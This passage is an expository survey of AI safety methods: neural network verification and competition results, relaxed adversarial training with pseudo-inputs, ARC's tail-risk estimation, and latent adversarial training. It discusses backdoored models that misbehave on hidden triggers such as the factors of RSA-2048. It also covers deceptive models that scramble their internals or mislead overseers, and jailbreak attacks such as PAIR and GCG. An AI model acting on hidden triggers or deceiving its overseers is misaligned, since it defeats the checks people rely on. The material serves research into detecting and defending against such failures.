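The theorem applies to methods that relax each ReLU using only the range of its own input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) goes beyond the theorem's limit by treating the ReLU and the weighted sum before it as a single function. Take h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation uses only the sum's range, −2 to 2, so it allows an output of 1 at the input (1, −1), where the true output is 0. The joint relaxation adds the constraints h ≤ x₁ + 1 and h ≤ x₂ + 1, and the second forces the output to 0 at that input.

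The number of such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a linear-time method for identifying the constraint that a given point violates most, so their algorithms add constraints only as needed. Their fast backward method certified more images than the best possible triangle-based method.

Another approach, used by the kPoly method, constrains several units together. If the example has a second unit, h′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a separate region for each unit allows both to output 1 at the input (0, 0), for a total of 2. In the real network, h + h′ never exceeds x₁ + 1, and adding this as a constraint limits the total at (0, 0) to 1. The bound is still loose, since the true total is 0. Multi-neuron constraints are tighter but take more time to find and use.

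Branch-and-bound made the largest difference in practice. The verifier picks a unit whose input can have either sign and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. In each case the ReLU is linear, so that unit needs no relaxation. The larger of the two bounds holds for the original problem. If it is still above T, the verifier splits again. Once every unit has a fixed sign, nothing is left to relax, so with enough time the method is complete for ReLU networks. Splitting n undecided units could produce 2ⁿ cases, but the verifier can stop splitting a branch as soon as its bound falls below T.

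Branch-and-bound needs a great many bounds, so it favours ones that are quick to compute. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes them by backward linear propagation on GPUs and uses an extra dual variable to enforce each split. It also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that all real runs of the network satisfy but some relaxed points violate. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools seem to be converging on this combination of linear bounds and branching. Each bound may be looser than the one from Salman and colleagues' linear programs, but computing thousands of them on smaller cases gives a tighter overall bound.

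### What verifiers can certify now

The annual competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points. In 2025, α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It won again in 2026 with 2,344.0 out of 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' counts for the 2026 main track, which had 3,373 questions.

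| Tool | Safety proofs | Failures found | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds, without branching. It found 85% as many failures as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference is because the organisers count SuperSimple's results on 17 benchmarks and the winner's on all 24. Still, the results suggest that simple attacks now find most of the failures that anyone can find on these benchmarks, while proofs depend heavily on more elaborate methods.

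The winner settled 94% of the questions, but that rate may not hold for the questions people care about. Teams propose the benchmarks and vote on them, each benchmark has to fit a time budget, and many of the networks are very small.

Certified accuracy better indicates what is possible on standard image tasks. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed alteration changes the answer. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers that the report describes as state of the art. The table shows the best certified accuracy at each alteration size, where 2/255 means each colour value can change by up to 2 of its 255 steps.

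| Pictures and alteration size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Ordinary accuracy is low at 8/255 because training for certification reduces it. Some of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy comes from unfinished proofs. A wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but only 60.28% certified accuracy, because α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.33% of the images. The network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. Better training may therefore bring little benefit until verifiers become faster.

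The largest network in the competition is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has 18 questions, which allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because even a large network has few undecided units when the set of allowed inputs is narrow. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to have more undecided units while computing the same function, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

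### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to certify than ReLU networks of similar size. The competition's two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced the standard layer normalisation with a simpler component.

Much of the difficulty comes from attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one position in a text with key vectors from other positions, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs a weighted average. Ataei proves that the product of query and key is the hard part. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens when the query and the tokens can both vary within boxes, but an exact algorithm runs in polynomial time when the query is fixed.

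Ataei's certificates cover single heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The older methods bound one operation at a time and add up the separate worst cases, even if no single input causes them all. Interval bounds were loose on the small worked network for the same reason. But bounding what the model writes would take much more than bounding one head for small changes to the vectors it reads.

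*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It builds an enclosure from the network's derivatives and enlarges it by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the certification rate was 54% at a radius of 0.002, but tests found unsound cases. A multiplier of 2.0 lowered the rate to 40%, and the tests found no unsound cases among 150 combinations of sample and radius. This is useful evidence, but when a multiplier is chosen because random samples and attacks find no violations, the enclosure may still miss some real outputs, just as a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one.

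Researchers often study a language model through a simpler replacement network whose features they can interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies, one layer at a time, a bound on how far such a replacement can differ from the real layer when someone swaps words for synonyms. For GPT-2, the bounds were much larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose verification can't fully explain the increase. Training the replacement with the verifier in mind reduced the certified difference by about 90% at one layer.

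They would like to carry the set of allowed inputs through the entire model, but current verifiers can't do this yet. Instead, they build a separate set at each layer from the hidden states that altered sentences produce. The bound is proven for every point in that set, but the method doesn't prove that every allowed input ends up inside it, which the previous section called containment.

According to *Veriphi* (2026), *BEAVER* (2025) verifies language models without relaxing the network, by systematically exploring the texts a model can generate. It handles prefix-closed constraints, such as "never output this string", which means that if a text satisfies the constraint, so does every beginning of that text. The method suits rules about the wording of an answer better than rules about its consequences.

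### How sound methods fail in practice

The soundness argument assumes exact arithmetic, but most verifiers compute with rounded numbers. A solver may return a dual solution that slightly violates its constraints, and its bound may then be slightly too low. Ataei corrects for this by recomputing the bound from the dual solution with an explicit allowance for rounding. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. Neither correction automatically covers rounding in the deployed network, which Szász and colleagues exploited to make verifiers give wrong results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers can't certify that the software itself is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems written in plain C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

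Rounding can also make it unclear whether a failure is real. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Under the 2026 rules, a failure that appears only within a small output tolerance earns full points but can't be used to refute another tool's proof.

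The choice of tolerance had a large effect on SobolBox, which uses an attack as a verifier. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and answers "safe" if the values it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 it had 55 incorrect or unsupported answers under strict scoring and 437 with the tolerance. Many of its "safe" answers were within rounding error of a failure.

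Ordinary bugs can also make a verifier give wrong answers. Most of the wrong answers in 2026, 955 of them, came from a new tool called Agate. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The organisers use benchmarks with known answers to catch such errors. One benchmark consists of networks built from 100 logical formulas, and half of the networks have a failing input. Passing these tests, however, doesn't show that a verifier has no bugs.

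A stronger remedy is to make the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, base such a checker on the Farkas lemma, which is closely related to duality. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers that combine them into an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. Finding the multipliers may take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do exactly. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a proof with every "safe" verdict.

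Even a correct proof covers only the stated inputs and score. A competition benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves. The movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a certificate for movements that small doesn't show that the answer will stay the same when the robot takes a step. A benchmark for object detection counts a network as safe if at least one of its boxes still identifies the right object, so a network could pass even if it also output boxes for several objects that weren't there.

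### The specification objection

All these certificates depend on a score that someone can write down. That is feasible for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and five outputs for the possible turns. Their designers wrote ten properties as inequalities. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls such conditions "properties" rather than "specifications". The format the competition introduced in 2026 can also describe relations between several networks, but someone still has to supply them.

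Critics object that nobody can define "catastrophic" with a formula for a system that writes text or acts in the world. People can often recognise a disaster, but they can't list in advance every output that would cause one. A proof about a simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, would leave most of the danger uncovered.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has two replies. One is that the score can be a learned model of the overseer, the person or group whose judgement of the system's behaviour counts. This model can be very slow, because it defines what the verifier must prove and doesn't have to run alongside the deployed system. The verifier would have to show that no allowed input makes the fast network do something the slow model rates above T.

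Verification already uses learned scores on a small scale. One competition benchmark joins a network that generates road pictures to another that estimates the distance to the car in each picture. The verifier treats the pair as a single network and checks whether the estimate always matches the requested distance. A judge of catastrophe could be joined to a system in the same way, but it would be far larger, and the verifier would have to bound its computation as well as the system's.

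If the judge fails to detect some kind of harm, a system that causes it could also score low on every input and receive such a certificate. Christiano's other reply, amplification, is meant to make the judge more capable by having a human overseer work with many copies of an AI assistant. Each copy handles part of a question, so that together they can evaluate behaviour too complicated for the human alone. This could reduce the number of harms the judge misses, provided the assistants are reliable. But it would also add many more model runs to the computation that the verifier has to bound, and current methods can't yet carry a set of inputs through the whole of GPT-2 with a proof at every step.

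## Relaxing the inputs: descriptions in place of concrete inputs

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano first proposed, lets the adversary describe a dangerous situation without producing an input that belongs to it. Unlike convex verification, it leaves the network's computation unchanged.

### A trigger that nobody can write down

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Christiano imagines a model that misbehaves if its input contains those primes and otherwise behaves well. The primes exist, so a failing input exists and V is above T. But an adversary that must write down a failing input has to factor the number first, even if it understands the model's rule perfectly. Adversarial training would therefore never penalise the rule. If someone later published the factors, they would start to appear in the model's inputs,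 and the model would misbehave.

The example works because checking a factorisation is far easier than finding one. In September 2026 Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic raised the public factoring record to 896 bits with help from the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists two primes of 135 digits each, and any computer can confirm their product in well under a second. RSA-2048 has more than twice as many bits, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers it still out of reach for non-quantum computers. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed it as unbroken on 1 December.

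With current methods, a sound verifier would probably return "unknown" for both this model and a harmless model of the same size.

Evan Hubinger worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, such as "the input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis", which was then an open problem. An adversary can prove that RSA-2048 has factors, but in 2019 nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed. One now does, and Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. A model with this trigger could have behaved well through years of use and then misbehaved as soon as someone pasted in the proof. Another such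 condition is "the input's SHA-512 hash is all zeros", where the hash is a 512-bit fingerprint of the text. Such inputs almost certainly exist, but nobody has proved it.

More testing doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n independent test inputs and will meet m more from the same distribution. Starting from a uniform prior over its failure rate, Hubinger calculates the chance of at least one failure as

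m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is just under 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. Even these figures assume that deployment resembles testing. That assumption fails for a model with the RSA trigger, because the factors that set it off are missing from every test and may be common in deployment.

### Pseudo-inputs and their two conditions

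Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary offer a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Formally, a pseudo-input is a predicate α, a function that is true of some inputs and false of others. The adversary succeeds if the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that satisfy α, even if no one can write one down.

Christiano sets two conditions for a useful class of pseudo-inputs:

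- It is still easy enough for the model to avoid behaving unacceptably on every one of them.
- If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

The two conditions are in tension, because a richer class of descriptions makes the adversary's task easier but the model's harder. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but exclude something like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The excluded description already assumes the failure, so even an excellent model would fail on it.

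The first condition is less demanding than it looks because "unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here. Hubinger counts honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting as acceptable. Deceiving the people in charge would be a natural example of unacceptable behaviour. The hope is that requiring a model to always behave acceptably won't make it much harder to train, and that a model which meets this requirement and performs well on average is good enough.

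Pseudo-inputs fit the optimiser's definition of a relaxation if the class includes "the input is exactly x" for every allowed x, because the adversary's new set of choices then contains the old one. The natural score for a description is the highest score of any allowed input that fits it, which makes the relaxed maximum exactly V. But this score is much harder to compute. Scoring a concrete input takes one run of the network, while scoring the description "any allowed input" requires finding V itself.

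### Hubinger's formula

In Hubinger's scheme, an amplified copy of the model under test judges these descriptions. This system, Amp(M), is a human overseer who can consult the model M while answering questions about M. As the adversary, Amp(M) picks the pseudo-input it considers most likely to make M act unacceptably. As the checker, it decides whether M is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. If it decides that M is, the scheme adds a penalty to M's training loss.

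This first version depends on banning the unfair descriptions in advance, and it treats a far-fetched situation as seriously as a likely one. Hubinger therefore replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Let F be the event that M behaves unacceptably on an input x that it meets in deployment. The estimate is

P(F) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(F given α)

P(α) is the probability that a deployment input fits the description. A far-fetched description now does little harm, because its P(α) is close to zero. For a good model, even "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" gets a low value, so we don't need to ban it.

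In training, the adversary proposes α, the overseer estimates both probabilities, and their product becomes the penalty. Some of the questions are mathematical, where it is unclear what a probability means, since a number either has certain factors or it doesn't. Hubinger suggests that the overseer instead name the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if both A and B are true and refunds the buyer if B is false. That price serves as the probability of A given B.

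For the RSA model, the adversary would look inside M, notice the test for the factors, and propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer would estimate how often deployment inputs will contain the factors and how M would behave on those inputs. This doesn't require factoring RSA-2048, but without the factors nobody can run M on such an input, so the overseer has to estimate M's behavior by understanding how M works.

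### The maximum is a lower bound

The formula has an approximation sign, and the error goes in one direction. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(α) · P(F given α) = P(α and F) ≤ P(F)

Each description therefore accounts for at most all of the failures, so the largest product is a lower bound on P(F), even with perfect estimates.

Suppose a model has two triggers. When the input contains a date in 2030, which happens with probability 0.001, the model fails half the time. When the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which happens with probability 0.0001, the model always fails. No input meets both conditions, and the model never fails on any other input.

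| Description α | P(α) | P(F given α) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date is in 2030 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| The input contains the factors | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Either of these | 0.0011 | 0.545 | 0.0006 |
| Any input | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| An input on which the model fails | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |

The true failure probability is 0.0006, but the best single trigger gives only 0.0005. If the limit were 0.00055, an adversary that could name only one trigger at a time would wrongly pass the model.

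The gap can be much larger. If a model has a thousand separate triggers, each of which has a probability of one in a million and always causes a failure, then its failure probability is 0.001, and the best single trigger accounts for a thousandth of that.

The maximum equals P(F) only if one description covers essentially all the failures. Hubinger originally wrote that the description had to fit the failing inputs and no others. A reader pointed out in the comments that it can also fit harmless inputs, as the description "any input" does.

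The description "any input" is exact for every model, but it doesn't help the overseer, who must estimate the model's overall failure rate without any hint about where to look. "An input on which the model fails" is equally exact and equally unhelpful, because it moves the whole difficulty into the first factor. Hubinger accepts this and says that the work has to happen either in the description or in the overseer's judgement of it.

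Adding the products instead of taking the largest would give an upper bound if the descriptions cover every failure. If a model has at most k triggers and training has pushed the product for each below δ, the total is below kδ. Both arguments require knowing that the list is complete, which is containment again. A list of triggers that an adversary happened to find doesn't establish this.

A lower bound can still be useful in training. Once the model stops failing on one description, the adversary can move on to the next, much as PGD supplies new failing inputs in ordinary adversarial training. But when the adversary has no more descriptions to propose, this doesn't prove that the model has no failures left, just as a failed attack doesn't.

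### Where the guarantee comes from

Hubinger knows that the formula needs support and lists what the overseer and the adversary would have to achieve. For some small risk ε:

- If the overseer puts the probability of failure in deployment below ε, it really is below ε.
- If a model's probability of failure is above ε, some description exists that will convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
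- Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer confidently puts below ε.

The first requirement is soundness, with "the risk is below ε" in place of "no allowed input fails". If it holds, the overseer can answer the question about "any input" directly, and a low answer guarantees low risk without an adversary. A larger class of descriptions doesn't fix a failure of soundness. An overseer who has missed the RSA test inside the model may well give a low estimate for "any input", and may also give one for "an input that contains the factors", since there is no such input to try.

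The guarantee could come from the adversary instead, but an unsuccessful search would prove the model good only if every bad model had a convincing description and the adversary were certain to find it. Allowing more descriptions doesn't make the search certain to succeed. The overseer would also have to recognise the right description when it came up, which takes much the same understanding of the model.

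The fourth requirement serves as a completeness condition. Without it, an overseer could satisfy the first requirement by calling every model risky, and no model would ever pass. Hubinger thinks the fourth requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Uncertainty helps to catch bad models, because the adversary needs only a moderately plausible story about how an opaque model might fail. But approving a good model takes confidence that the overseer doesn't have by default.

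Even a correct answer is weaker than a certificate that V is at most T, because it permits failing inputs as long as deployment is unlikely to include them. So ε has to shrink as the model is used more. With a failure probability of 0.0006 per input, a model would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 independent uses. A failure probability of one in a hundred billion per input would keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a billion uses.

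### What the overseer would have to see

Since the overseer can't sample inputs that contain the factors, the estimates have to rely on transparency, the ability to look inside a model and understand what it does. Hubinger gives reasons to think this could work. The overseer only has to predict whether M would behave unacceptably on such inputs. A condition that M has no information about and can't test shouldn't affect M's behaviour, so the overseer can ignore it. And an amplified version of M should have information about every condition that M has information about.

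The argument applies better to deliberate misbehaviour than to accidents. In the small network with two hidden units, every input between 0.48 and 0.52 fails when T is 0.48. Neither hidden unit tests for that interval, and the failures come from how the two combine. Hubinger can ignore many such cases because he counts honest mistakes as acceptable, but a reader who also wants protection from mistakes can't ignore them.

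Hubinger requires the amplified model to know more about M than M does, which is a demanding target. To work towards it, people can inspect a trained model with interpretability tools, reward it during training for being easy to inspect, or design it with separate parts for separate jobs. In one version of this design, one part would hold the model's picture of the world, another would search for plans, and a third would hold its objective. The overseer could then check the objective directly and confirm that the other parts favour no particular goal. One commenter doubted that intelligent systems will divide so neatly, and Hubinger answered that this division was a minor point of the proposal. Hubinger writes that if no adequate transparency method exists, the whole approach "seems to have little chance of working".

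Using the model to oversee itself adds a further difficulty, because if M is deceptive, its copies may give the overseer deceptive answers. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and suggests relying on an older version that people already trust. Suppose it takes at least r training steps before a new version could deceive the amplified old one. Before r steps have passed, the old version searches the intermediate versions for the point where unacceptable behaviour began, and training restarts from just before it. Each approved version can then oversee the next stretch of training. This works only if people trust the first version and don't overestimate r. If they overestimate r, a deceptive version can get through and oversee every later version.

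### Proposing a description and checking one

Another commenter on Hubinger's post objected that the adversary has the harder job, since finding a solution is often much harder than checking one in computer science. The adversary must find α among an enormous number of possible descriptions before deployment, whereas the model only has to recognise the situation when it occurs. The model may not even "know" in advance that it would misbehave there. If so, pseudo-inputs spare the adversary from having to find the factors in the RSA example, but it still has to think of asking about them.

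The commenter also suggested an answer, which is that a model might need to have already considered a situation in order to misbehave in it. That would make the adversary's job easier. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must contain some test for them, and the adversary can read that test out of the model instead of inventing it. The commenter set aside the case of suboptimality alignment, which Hubinger had raised in conversation. In this case, a model behaves well only because it hasn't yet reasoned enough or learned enough about its situation. It contains no test to find, because the reasoning that would lead it to misbehave hasn't happened yet. The overseer would have to work out what the model would conclude in situations it has never considered.

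The commenter's answer also assumes that the test is readable. A model could run the same test in scrambled form, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function takes a great deal of computation in general. A properly cautious overseer would refuse to approve such a model, which keeps the verdict sound but may exclude the most capable models. Latent adversarial training doesn't require reading the test, because the adversary can change the hidden state directly.

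Training on the overseer's verdict raises a different worry. If training penalises a model whenever it looks unacceptable, the model may learn to look acceptable, which would make the bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agrees that this is one of the main concerns, but answers that the verdict needs to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Before that point the danger is ordinary overfitting, which Hubinger considers solvable, and training could use the verdict to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception. One candidate is myopia, roughly a lack of interest in long-term consequences. The post offers no experiment to support this hope about how training will go.

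P(α) is also hard to estimate, because it is a forecast about the world. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's result is theoretical and that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai doesn't expect it to threaten today's encryption. An overseer estimating the RSA trigger's probability that week would have had to judge the rumours too. Hubinger notes that the overseer can be fairly uncertain about most descriptions, as long as the combined probability can still be brought below the overseer's prior estimate of failure in deployment. To approve a model, however, the overseer's estimate must also fall below ε. If ε is one in a hundred billion, the overseer can rarely approve a model with a trigger that might plausibly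 become common.

The forecast also depends on training. If the adversary proposes a description and training removes the failure, the model that people eventually deploy will differ from the current one and may affect the world differently. A commenter suggested asking what would happen if training stopped now and people deployed the current model, which at least gives the question a definite meaning.

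According to the same commenter, Hubinger came to prefer a version that drops pseudo-inputs and has the overseer inspect the model directly for a property such as myopia. This fits the lower-bound analysis, because the soundness of the verdict never depended on the descriptions.

### Estimating the risk by calculation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to compute the overseer's estimate from the network's weights instead of relying on human judgement. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the planned methods as instances of the relaxations that relaxed adversarial training needs. These methods would detect a risk of failure without anyone finding an input that fails or proposing a description.

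The basic version joins the model to a detector of catastrophic outputs and treats the pair as one network. It starts from a probability distribution over inputs, such as a Gaussian, and approximates the distribution of hidden states at each layer by another Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. It then estimates the probability that the detector fires. An adversary can choose the input distribution that maximizes this probability, and training can lower it.

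Like interval bounds, the procedure passes a summary of the hidden states from layer to layer, but its summary is an approximation and may not contain the true values. Suppose the detector fires only when 20 features of the network are active at once, and each is active with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is the estimate ARC gives for a case like this. If they always occur together, it is 1/100, even though the individual probabilities are the same.

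Small logical formulas show that an estimate that assumes independence can be too low or too high. Because it can be too low, it is not a certificate. Suppose a model fails exactly when four random true-or-false values satisfy both "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₂ or x₄". Each clause holds with probability 7/8, so treating them as independent gives a failure probability of 0.766, but the true probability is 0.8125. In ARC's example, with three clauses and five variables, the independence estimate is 0.67 and the true probability is 0.625.

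Accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so ARC doesn't expect it in every case. But if training selected a trigger because it is likely to occur, the training process contains the information that made the selection possible, and ARC hopes an estimator could use the same information to detect the risk. As of the 2024 essay, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws concrete inputs from a distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the change in distribution.

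Even a perfect calculation would apply only to the chosen input distribution. ARC gives the example of a deceptive system that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve. If the people who choose the distribution don't anticipate the solution, the estimate can be exactly right for their inputs and still miss the failure. ARC says the estimate would have to incorporate whatever the system knows about the inputs it will meet.

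## Relaxing the hidden states: latent adversarial training

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the adversary changes the network's hidden state directly, and the rest of the network computes an output that people can score in the usual way. LAT therefore needs neither descriptions of inputs nor an overseer who predicts what the model would do.

### Flipping a switch without its trigger

Researchers trained image classifiers on perturbed hidden states as early as 2018, to make them resist small changes to images with little compute. Adam Jermyn proposed LAT in 2022 for a different purpose, as a form of relaxed adversarial training. He considered a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem, similar to Christiano's RSA example. The adversary can't produce the solution, but it may be able to find the change in the model's hidden states that the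 solution would cause.

Suppose one number in the hidden state, u, is 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. Let the score be ReLU(2u − 1), with a threshold of 0.5. Every input that people can write today gives u = 0 and a score of 0. An adversary that sets u to 1 gets a score of 1 without factoring anything. Training might then lower the weight on u from 2 to 1.4, which brings the score at u = 1 down to 0.4. That is below the threshold, so the model would behave acceptably even if someone published the factors.

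Without limits, this adversary can always make the model fail. For example, if a language model should never write the word "kill", the adversary can push the last layer's activations towards that word, whatever the model has learned. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change only a fraction of the activations in a layer, such as 10%, and capping the size of each change. Limits that are too loose are easy to notice, because the model fails every time. Jermyn also wanted the adversary to be a simple search procedure, since a capable model might have aims of its own.

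Jermyn didn't expect LAT to work on a model that is already deceptive, because such a model might scramble its computation so that no small change has a predictable effect. LAT would have to start early, when deception would probably still consist of a simple test of whether the model is in training, connected to a switch. One reader asked whether LAT would push an honest model towards scrambled internals, since scrambling is one way to resist the adversary. Another replied that a model could do this only if it knew its own activations and could control them. That answers the concern only for deliberate scrambling, because gradient descent could favour scrambled internals without the model intending it.

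### The training loop

Write f for the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g for the rest, so that the output is g(f(x)). One round of LAT goes as follows:

1. Run a training example x through f to get its hidden state h = f(x).
2. Add a vector δ to h, run g on h + δ, and compute the loss.
3. Change δ in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten it if its length exceeds a limit ε. Repeat a fixed number of times.
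4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss.

The objective that Casper and colleagues state is

min over θ of Σᵢ max { L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

where θ stands for the parameters of both f and g, and yᵢ is the desired output for example xᵢ. This is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation moved from the input to the hidden state.

For language models, searching over hidden states takes much less compute than searching over prompts. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a small gradient step rarely leads from one real prompt to another, and searching over real prompts takes many runs of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, which trains against optimised strings of text. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while their LAT method needed 9 times as many.

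The search still takes most of the computation in LAT. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight gradient steps account for about two thirds of it. For language models that classify text, they reduced the total computation by 29.6% on average by searching on a pruned copy of the model and training only a small added module, though this made the models moderately less robust.

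In the basic version, the adversary tries to make the desired output less likely, whatever replaces it. It can succeed by making a chatbot write nonsense, which is rarely the failure people worry about. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore give the adversary a target. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, and the adversary chooses δ to minimise

−log P(r | h + δ) − log(1 − P(c | h + δ))

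The first term is small when the harmful answer is likely, and the second is small when the refusal is unlikely. The model trains on the same expression with r and c exchanged and δ still applied. Another term, computed without perturbation, preserves the model's answers to harmless requests. The adversary can change the hidden states of the prompt but not those of the answer. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, usually worked better than perturbing one.

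### The first tests on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues wanted models to withstand failures that developers haven't foreseen. They perturbed hidden states as a substitute for examples of those failures, not to defend against someone who can edit hidden states. They therefore tested their models on attacks and triggers that the defensive training didn't include.

Each experiment began with a network containing planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a particular response. The network was then trained further on clean data with either adversarial changes to the input, adversarial changes to the hidden state, or random changes to the hidden state. For text, the input changes were made to the numerical vectors that represent the words, not to the words themselves.

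The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with eight trojans. Four responded to a patch pasted onto the picture and four to a natural feature already in some pictures. Casper and colleagues also tested 18 kinds of attack that the training hadn't used. They plotted accuracy on clean pictures against robustness for many runs and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs, known as the Pareto curve. LAT improved this area by 68% more than input-space training did for both the unseen attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. Most of the networks saved during input-space training were less robust to the unseen attacks than before that training began.

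The advantage was much smaller for text classification. With a model that detects descriptions of people being injured, LAT's improvement was 1.1% greater on adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% greater on trojans.

The last experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and gave mixed results. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on desirable and undesirable text and implanted eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense string. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour by training on desirable text alone. LAT removed trojans better than input-space training on one dataset and worse on another, although the trojans were the same. In some runs, every kind of training made a trojan more entrenched. None of the three kinds of perturbation included the trigger, so nothing in the training directly penalised the response to it.

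The comparison also somewhat favours LAT, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept one that gave high clean and robust performance. A developer can't measure robustness to an attack that nobody has thought of, so they might choose a worse layer. Even so, the image results are good evidence for LAT's hypothesis that perturbing hidden states can protect against failures that input perturbations miss.

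### Training against a known kind of harm

Targeted LAT gave stronger results on language models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. The last column shows results for refusal training with perturbations to both the word vectors and the hidden states, so the improvement isn't due to hidden-state perturbations alone.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
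|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided search for a string of text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

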